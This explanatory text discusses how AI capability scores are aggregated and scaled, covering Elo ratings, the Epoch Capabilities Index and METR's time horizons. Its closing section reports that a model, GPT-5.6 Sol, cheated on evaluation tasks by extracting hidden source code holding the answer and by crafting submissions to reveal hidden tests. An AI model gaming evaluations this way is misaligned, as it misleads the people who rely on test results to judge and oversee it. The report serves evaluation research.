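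When the pool of competing models is fixed, win rates are harder to manipulate than average scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to rank that model first. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rates and 13 under the arithmetic mean. A very large gain on one task can make up for poor results elsewhere in an average, but in a win rate it counts for no more than first place on that task. The calculation doesn't cover a developer who adds models to the pool.

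### Choosing a summary

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, denies that any one method of aggregation can suit every purpose. An evaluator can still choose between methods by asking what the scores have in common:

- If the reader has a known workload, add up the time, cost or completed jobs over that workload, and divide by a reference system's total last.
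- If there is no known workload but every score has a true zero and the reader wants a typical ratio, use the geometric mean.
- If the zeros are conventions but the evaluator can defend the gap between low and high as equally important on every test, use the arithmetic mean of normalised scores, and state any cap.
- If only the order on each test is reliable, use win rates and publish the fixed list of systems behind them.

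When none of these conditions clearly holds, it is better to publish the separate scores than to combine them into one number. Even when one does hold, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with another plausible upper reference and with each task left out in turn. In the five-task example, leaving out task 5 turns A's lead of 433 to 82 into a deficit of 41 to 65, so the overall result depends more on the choice of tasks than on the systems.

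## Building a scale around reference models

Evaluators can also build a scale without a human reference, by choosing one or two AI models as anchors and placing every other model relative to them. The simplest data are paired comparisons, in which two models answer the same request and a judge picks the better answer. Benchmark results also work if a statistical model treats each benchmark as another kind of opponent.

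### Strengths and Elo ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that A beats B is

a / (a + b)

A's odds of winning are therefore a to b. With strengths of 3 and 1, the odds are 3 to 1, so A wins 75% of the time. Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, but adding the same number to each does not. Adding 1 to both strengths in this example would change the odds to 2 to 1. Strengths therefore form a ratio scale. A competitor with zero strength would lose to anyone with a positive strength, and doubling a competitor's strength doubles its odds against every opponent.

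The model makes testable predictions. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C must be 6 to 1, so A should win 86% of their comparisons. If A wins only 60%, no set of strengths fits all three results. Where the predictions hold, strengths have an advantage over mean win rates, because adding a weak system raises the others' mean win rates but doesn't change A's odds against B.

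Elo ratings, best known from chess, are a logarithm of these strengths:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + constant

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning. Adding 1,000 to every rating leaves the odds unchanged, because it multiplies every strength by the same number (about 316), but it changes the ratios between ratings. A player rated 1,500 has 1.5 times the rating of a player at 1,000, and after the addition the ratio is 1.25 (2,500 to 2,000). The odds between them are 17.8 to 1 in both cases. A strength of zero would correspond to a rating of minus infinity, so an Elo rating of 0 is an ordinary point on the scale.

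### The anchor of a leaderboard

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a website where members of the public compare the answers of two anonymous, randomly chosen chatbots, and ranked the chatbots with Elo ratings. In chess, Elo ratings change after every game, which suits players who improve or decline but makes the result depend on the order of the games. For chatbots that stay the same, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once is better. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software does this and produces all of the site's current leaderboards.

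Votes determine only the gaps between ratings, so whoever runs a leaderboard has to choose an anchor that sets their overall level. One option is to fix the average. Suppose three models have ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and a fourth is added that is 100 points stronger than the best of them. If the average must stay at 1,000, the three older models each lose 50 points without having changed. The other option is to fix the rating of one named model, so that new models don't shift the rest. The fixed model then shows no uncertainty, because its rating is chosen rather than estimated from votes. Either way, a rating of 1,400 means little on its own, and a reader comparing ratings from two dates has to know whether the anchor was the same on both.

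Anchoring a scale to a reference model doesn't remove bias from the gaps between ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers could test models on the Arena through undisclosed private testing and publish only selected scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives each rating a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. The paper also finds that companies with closed models received more of the Arena's data than open-source developers did, which allowed them to fit their models to the Arena's voters. It also reports that the Arena retired many models without notice, which made the rankings less reliable.

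### Why winning odds are not amounts of ability

Bradley–Terry strengths have a true zero, but a model with twice the strength of another isn't necessarily twice as capable, because the strengths depend on the kind of contest as well as on the competitors. Suppose A beats B in 60% of single games, so its strength is 1.5 times B's. If they play matches of three games instead, A wins 65% of the matches and its strength is 1.84 times B's. In matches of 101 games, A wins about 98% and its strength is nearly 50 times B's. The ratio grows because luck matters less in a longer match, even though neither model's skill has changed.

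In chess, the best programs almost never lose to people, so their strength relative to any human player is enormous and hard to estimate. Few people would conclude that the programs are millions of times better at chess, partly because much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. A chatbot's strength on a leaderboard likewise reflects how often voters prefer its answers to the requests they happen to make. If two chatbots answer most of these requests correctly, the votes may depend largely on tone or layout, and the odds would be a poor guide to which one could solve a harder problem.

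### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Elo ratings need no human judge, because a benchmark question can also act as an opponent. A model that answers correctly has beaten the question, and a question that defeats strong models is a strong opponent. Ho and colleagues apply this idea to whole benchmarks, so that they can compare models that have taken different tests. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

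score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how fast the score rises around that point. One extra point of capability multiplies the model's odds of success by e^slope.

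Two benchmarks in the index have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The estimated slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to submit working code, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the benchmark of coloured grids.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The effect of a ten-point gain on the index depends on the benchmark. Going from 140 to 150 roughly doubles the odds of success on WeirdML, from 0.64 to 1.44, but multiplies them by about eight on ARC-AGI, from 0.33 to 2.57. To go from 20% to 80% success, a model needs about 35 more index points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

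Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of published scores with many empty cells. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how far the model's capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. The calculation does not use release dates or the amount of computing power that went into a model.

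### How two models fix the zero and the unit

The scores can't determine a zero or a unit for the index. If we add 50 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the expected scores. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, the expected scores also stay the same. The analyst has to remove both freedoms by decision. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The present index first requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then converts the results with

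index = 130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

where C is a model's capability on the first scale, C₁ is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and C₂ is GPT-5's. This puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is the same formula as for a normalised score, with two AI models in place of random play and a human tester.

On the published scale, GPT-5's value is 150/130, or 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On the original paper's scale, it is 2.65/1.81, or 1.46 times. Neither ratio shows how many times more capable GPT-5 is. Ratios of differences change much less between the two scales. The last two columns below give each model's position as a fraction of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, calculated from the values in Ho and colleagues' paper and in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

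| Model | Original scale | Published scale | Share of the way, original | Share of the way, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.8 | −25% | −21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 136.4 | 42% | 32% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 142.3 | 56% | 61% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.8 | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150.0 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns would agree exactly if nothing but the zero and the unit had changed. They differ, by as much as ten percentage points for o1-mini, because Epoch estimated the two sets of values from different collections of scores.

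Epoch publishes a margin of error for every model except the two anchors. Its method produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities and converts each set separately, always placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The anchors therefore have no margin, even though Epoch doesn't know their capabilities exactly. That uncertainty becomes part of the margin for every other model. For example, if one set gives Claude 1.0, GPT-5 3.0 and a third model 3.4, the third model's index is 154. If another set gives them 1.2, 2.8 and 3.4, the third model's index is 157.5, although its own capability is still 3.4.

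Models far from the anchors often have much less certain positions. In Epoch AI's values of September 2026, o3 has an index of 147.1 with a 90% interval about 3 points wide. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, has an index of 54.3 with an interval from 32.6 to 71.8. The main cause may be a shortage of informative scores, but any error in the distance between the anchors also shifts other models' positions in proportion to their distance from the anchors.

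### What sets the size of a step

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values of the index meaningless by themselves but describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, the two jumps are equal in that both multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same number, which is about eight for ARC-AGI. The expected ARC-AGI score rises from 25% to 72% in the higher jump, but only from about 0.007% to 0.06% in the lower one. No ordinary test could detect a rise that small, so the evidence for the size of the lower jump has to come from easier benchmarks and the assumption that the same formula applies to all of them.

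The logistic curve is a link function, which turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a probability of success or an expected score. Other S-shaped curves would keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. The table shows the distances between three models that score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark, under the logistic curve and under two common alternatives that approach one end of the range faster than the other.

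| Link function | Step from 50% to 73% | Step from 73% to 88% | Second step as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Log-log | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.14 |

Depending on the curve, progress from the first model to the third was steady, slowed down or sped up. Results from many benchmarks can rule out some curves, but only if a single shape has to fit all of them. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, we could stretch the upper part of the capability scale as much as we like and bend every curve to match, without changing any expected score. The spacing of the index therefore depends on the assumption that all the curves have the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched.

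Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for its simplicity. They assume that a score rises in proportion to capability while a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, and note that real scores tend to follow S-shaped curves over time and as computing power increases. The assumption is close to a definition of equal steps in capability, while the observation loosely ties the index to time and computing power, which are outside the tests. In three families of Llama models, capability on the original scale rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, though not with computation itself. At the average rate, ten times as much computation added about 0.39 units, which is about 9 points on the published scale.

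The models' values on the index correlate with their plain ranks at about 0.97, so a moderate change in the link function would leave a graph of the last few years looking much the same. The change could still reverse a claim about two neighbouring steps, such as whether one new version of a model improved on its predecessor more than the next one did. The high correlation also means that the index adds only modest information beyond the order of the models.

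### What equal slopes would add

The Rasch model, used earlier for ratings by AI judges, is the special case in which all benchmarks have the same slope. Every benchmark then has the same curve, shifted left or right according to its difficulty. If the common slope were 0.1, a gain of ten points would multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on every benchmark.

Equal slopes would make the comparison between two models independent of the test. With unequal slopes, the odds of success for models at 140 and 150 differ by a factor of two on WeirdML and eight on ARC-AGI, so the size of the second model's lead depends on the benchmark. Equal slopes would also put the benchmarks in the same order of difficulty for all models. At present, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for a model at 150, although the index gives both benchmarks the same difficulty.

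The equal-slope condition would also provide evidence about the spacing. If an increase in difficulty cancels the same increase in capability anywhere on the scale, the steps are equal in a sense we can test against the scores. Conjoint measurement relies on this kind of trade-off. Raising e to the power of slope × capability would then give each model a strength like those in the Bradley–Terry model, with a true zero and meaningful ratios.

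Epoch would have to discard many benchmarks or design new ones to satisfy the condition, because the slopes of existing benchmarks clearly differ. Even then, the ratios would compare the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, not the ability behind the answers.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The index's best-known result comes from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the highest index value reached so far rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch's summary rounds to an acceleration of 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

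A ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the index, so the choice of anchors can't have produced this result. Ho and colleagues found a similar multiple, 1.95, on the original scale. However, the multiple does depend on the spacing of the index. If a point gained after the change represented only 54% as much capability as a point gained before it, there would have been no acceleration. At the lower end of Epoch's interval, 77% would be enough to eliminate the acceleration. Anyone defending the claim that progress accelerated therefore has to argue that the index doesn't stretch its upper part by that much.

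Whether progress has "sped up" also depends on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. If the index rose by a steady ten points a year, the time horizon would quadruple each year, say from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16. The gain would be 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second, so steady progress on the index would appear as rapid acceleration when measured in hours.

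Several features of the benchmarks could have stretched the scale. Benchmark developers usually choose a difficulty that separates the best models of the day, and the benchmarks released from 2024 on mostly tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024 and are particularly good at such tasks. If the tests shifted towards the strengths of the new models, what the index measures as "capability" may have shifted too. By one estimate, the slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times those of earlier ones, which fits this explanation. The index corrects for slopes, but the correction works only if the logistic curve fits old and new benchmarks equally well. The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven of the benchmarks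 added that July feed into the index.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the index with three other measures: the logarithm of the time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on tasks from the second version of WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, two separate lines and an exponential, and checked how well each predicted later results. All the measures except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for these three used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

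If companies began to release more models, each a small step ahead of the last, some methods could wrongly show faster progress. Epoch addressed this problem well by repeating the analysis with only major releases and with daily values interpolated between releases. Both checks led to the same broad conclusions.

The checks are weaker against the objection about test design. The three measures that sped up all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and companies have focused their training, so Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work. The index and the mathematics measure also combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones, so they could share an error where the tests are joined. WeirdML uses one set of tasks throughout and showed no acceleration. That could be because the acceleration in the other measures came from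 combining tests, or because recent training neglected the skills that WeirdML requires. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a moderate change. A more decisive check would be to run old and new models on one large set of tasks that nobody had selected with the new models in mind.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for finding a change in the rate of progress on simulated histories in which progress was perfectly steady, and it still detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. When Epoch drew new samples from the real results, the two-line model usually beat a single line, so the change is unlikely to be pure chance. But the frontier contained only 17 models, and Epoch didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve in this analysis.

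The role of reasoning models is also less clear than the averages suggest. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6. The top non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then by 11.1 points over the following year, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models therefore seem to have sped up as well, although the interval for GPT-4 is 9 points wide, so the 0.3-point rise could be far off.

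Scores on mathematics and programming tests probably improved faster after early 2024. The evidence doesn't establish that general capability grew 1.85 times as fast, because that figure is valid only if the scale's units are equally spaced across a period in which both the models and the tests changed.

### Placing people on the index

Because the index uses only AI models as reference points, a value such as 150 doesn't show how a model compares with a person. Adding people's benchmark scores to the table and estimating their capability in the same way could fix this. Researchers tried this in 2026 with nine groups, from average people to committees of experts in a field.

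Under the formula, a test-taker with higher capability than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people do almost perfectly on some puzzles that many models fail, and score close to chance on GPQA's science questions, which models answer well. No single number for each test-taker can reproduce both results. To put people and models on the same scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that are easy for people, including ARC-AGI. People's position on that scale depends heavily on this choice.

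A milder version of the problem occurs among AI models. Ho and colleagues found that their index underestimated Claude models' scores on a programming benchmark and overestimated them on GeoBench, which involves images. It underestimated Gemini models' scores on GeoBench. A single number still predicted most scores well, because models tend to be good or bad at many of the same things. It works much less well for comparing models with people, whose strengths are different.

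The researchers therefore described each test-taker by four capabilities: solving unfamiliar puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering questions from older benchmarks. This version was much better than the single line at predicting scores that had not been used to fit it. It placed the best models of August 2026 above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and about level with skilled generalists on long tasks. On unfamiliar puzzles, the models were probably better than average people but worse than experts.

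These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get a stable result, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists in every capability and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs average people were still ahead of the best models on unfamiliar puzzles. The comparison on older benchmarks is not informative about current models, because nobody had run the newest models on the tests that define it. Some of the human scores are also doubtful. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing.

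## Using human time as the unit

Another way to connect an AI scale with people is to measure each task by how long a person takes to do it. Time has a true zero, which a ratio scale requires, and this is the leading attempt at such a scale for AI capability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. They estimate that the horizon of the best systems grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

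The time horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long a system works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of estimates, explains that when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### How METR computes a horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person less than a minute. In one of these, the test-taker chooses which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the test-taker works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it.

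METR first times skilled people doing the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the arithmetic mean is 70. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts AI success better. The exceptions are the seven RE-Bench tasks, which METR rates at eight hours each because people had a fixed eight hours to do them.

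An AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. To find the horizon, METR fits the formula

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same logistic curve as in the Epoch index, but with human time in place of a difficulty estimated from AI scores.

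Suppose a system makes the same number of attempts at tasks of four lengths, with these results:

| Human time | Observed success | Fitted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| 64 minutes | 40% | 37% |
| 256 minutes | 10% | 12% |

The best fit has β = 0.71 and h = 37 minutes. Each doubling of the human time roughly halves the odds of success. The same curve reaches 80% success at just under 10 minutes, which is the system's 80% horizon. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

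Now suppose a new version of the system succeeds at 30% of the 256-minute tasks instead of 10%, with no other change. The fitted curve flattens, and the 50% horizon rises to 55 minutes. But the 80% horizon falls from almost 10 minutes to 8, although the new version is no worse at tasks of any length. The formula has only one slope, so results on long tasks also affect its predictions for short ones. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR acknowledges this problem and recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

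Broken tasks make horizons at very high success rates hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, no system can succeed more than 98% of the time, so every system's 99% horizon is zero. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can still have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

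### Whether twice the horizon means twice the capability

Minutes form a ratio scale, so one system's horizon can be described as twice another's if both systems attempted the same tasks and METR used the same human times. This does not establish that the first system is twice as capable, because capability may not be proportional to minutes.

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would represent more progress than everything from no capability to Opus 4.5, including the first computers, the first chatbots and the reasoning models. Few people would accept that description, even among those impressed by Opus 4.6.

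The two estimates are uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the same step is only about 40% as large as all the growth before it. But similar comparisons will keep arising as long as the horizon keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. Adding a constant to the horizon wouldn't solve the problem, because it leaves the differences unchanged.

Human time may grow much faster than difficulty. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer 7 × 8 in a second but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem from a doctoral examination. A doctoral student could finish the same problem in an hour. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, steady progress in ability will appear as exponential growth in minutes. The logarithm of the horizon would then be the better measure of ability, but it has no true zero. A one-minute horizon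 has a logarithm of zero when measured in minutes but not in seconds.

The best reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do two-hour tasks replaces twice as much paid work as one limited to one-hour tasks. That is true of a single task, but the total depends on how much work of each length there is. Suppose a company has 100 hours of work in one-hour tasks and 100 hours each in two-hour, four-hour and eight-hour tasks. If a system can do every task up to its horizon, it would cover 100 hours of work with a one-hour horizon and 400 with an eight-hour horizon, so making the horizon eight times longer only quadruples the work covered. The gain would be larger for a company with most of its work in long projects.

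METR also argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because a system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention will take longer. Estimating the time saved would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. A task's price may not even predict whether a system can do it. METR cites SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming, in which the payment for a task was unrelated to a model's success rate.

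### The nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether the task is short or long. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Its baseline is METR's formula with a single slope β for all systems, which had predicted success better than a separate slope for each system on 11 of the paper's 12 measures.

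They compared the baseline with two statistical models. Model 1 replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve f, shared by all the systems:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the system's ability. The curve can bend, but it can never imply that longer tasks are easier.

Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which equals f(log₂ t) plus one adjustment for the task's family (a group of similar tasks) and another for the task itself. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty. It also allows a system's repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results. If the attempts were independent, the baseline would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so running the same task again adds less information than an independent run would.

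To check the models' predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Keeping each family in one group prevented a model from being tested on tasks closely related to those used to fit it.

The 12 measures combine four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two scores rate the predicted probabilities, and the other two rate the horizons at 50% and 80%. The score for the 50% horizon, for example, penalises each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and each success on a longer one. Both models did better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the margin of error is too wide to establish a difference.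 For the strongest systems, the three methods give nearly the same success curves.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For these AI systems, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore only slightly harder, on average, than one that takes 3 minutes. A small gain in ability can move a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger gain. Both are tenfold increases, so they look equally large on METR's usual graph, which has a logarithmic axis.

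A fixed overhead in the human timings could explain part of the flat stretch. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that on tasks of 5–15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If reading takes five minutes, tasks with one and five minutes of real work have human times of 6 and 10 minutes, despite the fivefold difference in work. Nguyen and Fithian did not test this explanation.

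Gains in ability here are in log-odds, so their size depends on the choice of a logistic curve, as in the Epoch index. But the flat stretch doesn't depend much on that choice, because success rates barely change between 2 and 30 minutes and would barely change under any other reasonable curve.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in horizons. Their models don't use release dates, and they treat the growth over time as an empirical result. They also found, unexpectedly, that Model 2's ability estimates (α) explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, after they chose a zero and a unit for the estimates. METR's horizons matched these estimates more closely than they matched Model 2's own horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a better record of ability on an interval scale than of the length of task that each system can complete. If so, the straight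 line on the graph is informative, but a ratio between two horizons has no special meaning as a ratio of ability.

The nearly straight relationship outside the flat stretch might not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why new tasks that take several days or weeks should continue the pattern, and another flat or unusually steep stretch could appear.

### How the human reference moves the numbers

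How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors work on five issues from one of METR's software projects, and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. On another, a maintainer finished in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 and produced a solution that still needed changes.

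The AI systems' success on these issues was consistent with their horizons only when task length was measured in contractor time. If the same gap held everywhere, a one-hour horizon in contractor time would be 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time. Five issues are too few for a general conversion, but they show why METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by an employee who knows the project well.

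Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require interpreting what is on the screen. A horizon in minutes is therefore incomplete without a specified domain and group of people.

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, which makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 6. The geometric mean of the successful attempts is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 6 hours, the geometric mean of all three would be at least 3.6 hours. In the original study, only 286 of 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and people failed more often than they succeeded at many of the longest tasks.

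Kwa and colleagues left out failures partly because they had too few attempts to estimate how the chance of success grows with time spent on each task. Many failures also seemed to have little to do with difficulty, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. They accept that leaving out failures probably led them to underestimate the length of long tasks, and therefore the horizons of AI systems.

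Some tasks have no usable timings, so METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. This applied to 21 tasks in the original study and to 29% of the 228 tasks by the time of Nguyen and Fithian's analysis. METR says that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so the estimates matter most for measuring the newest systems.

According to METR, different conventions for measuring human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would by itself raise the average human times by about 25%. More skilled testers would shorten the human times, and counting failures as evidence of longer tasks would lengthen them.

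An error that multiplies every human time by the same number changes all the horizons but not their doubling time. An error that grows with task length has little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the tasks vary so widely in length. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks, and the underestimate grows steadily to a factor of 2 for tasks 10,000 times as long. Correcting the times would shorten the original doubling time of 207 days to about 193. But an error concentrated in the longest tasks could seriously distort the trend of the last year or two, and METR warns that it might be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 for this reason.

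### Comparing systems with people's own success rates

A 50% time horizon doesn't show whether a system is more reliable than a person, because people also fail at many tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their human testers in the same way as for AI systems and got only about 1.5 hours. They had expected about 8 hours, since they paid people to spend up to that long on a task, and they attribute much of the difference to the payment scheme.

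An alternative measure uses these human success rates directly, defining a system's horizon as the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses the human one. With t in minutes, the log-odds of success are about 2.55 − 0.39 log₂ t for people and 4.1 − 0.58 log₂ t for GPT-5. The curves cross at 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours, where people and GPT-5 both succeed roughly 35% of the time. GPT-5 is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. Its horizon by this measure is almost twice the 137 minutes it gets at a fixed 50% success rate.

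This comparison comes closer to what many readers want to know, but it can be extremely unstable. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 falls at nearly the same rate as the human curve, so the two don't cross until 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. No task in the suite takes more than a few days, so this figure shows only that the curves are almost parallel. If people completed 16-hour tasks 50% of the time, instead of the 22% that the fitted human curve implies, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes.

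The human success rates are therefore too weak to support a single number. An evaluator could instead pay the human testers in a way that doesn't reward giving up, then report human and system success rates at the task lengths people attempted. If people succeed at 40% of eight-hour tasks and a system succeeds at 55%, the system is more reliable at that length. This comparison doesn't require extending either curve beyond the data.

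### Where the range ends

To estimate a system's 50% horizon well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. If a system succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond them. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The following month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

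METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives an estimate of 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

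Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the system could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the system would not have solved the task, which may underestimate its ability. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as the same as doing the work. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it isn't neutral either. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, while the longest tasks in the suite take a person about 30 hours.

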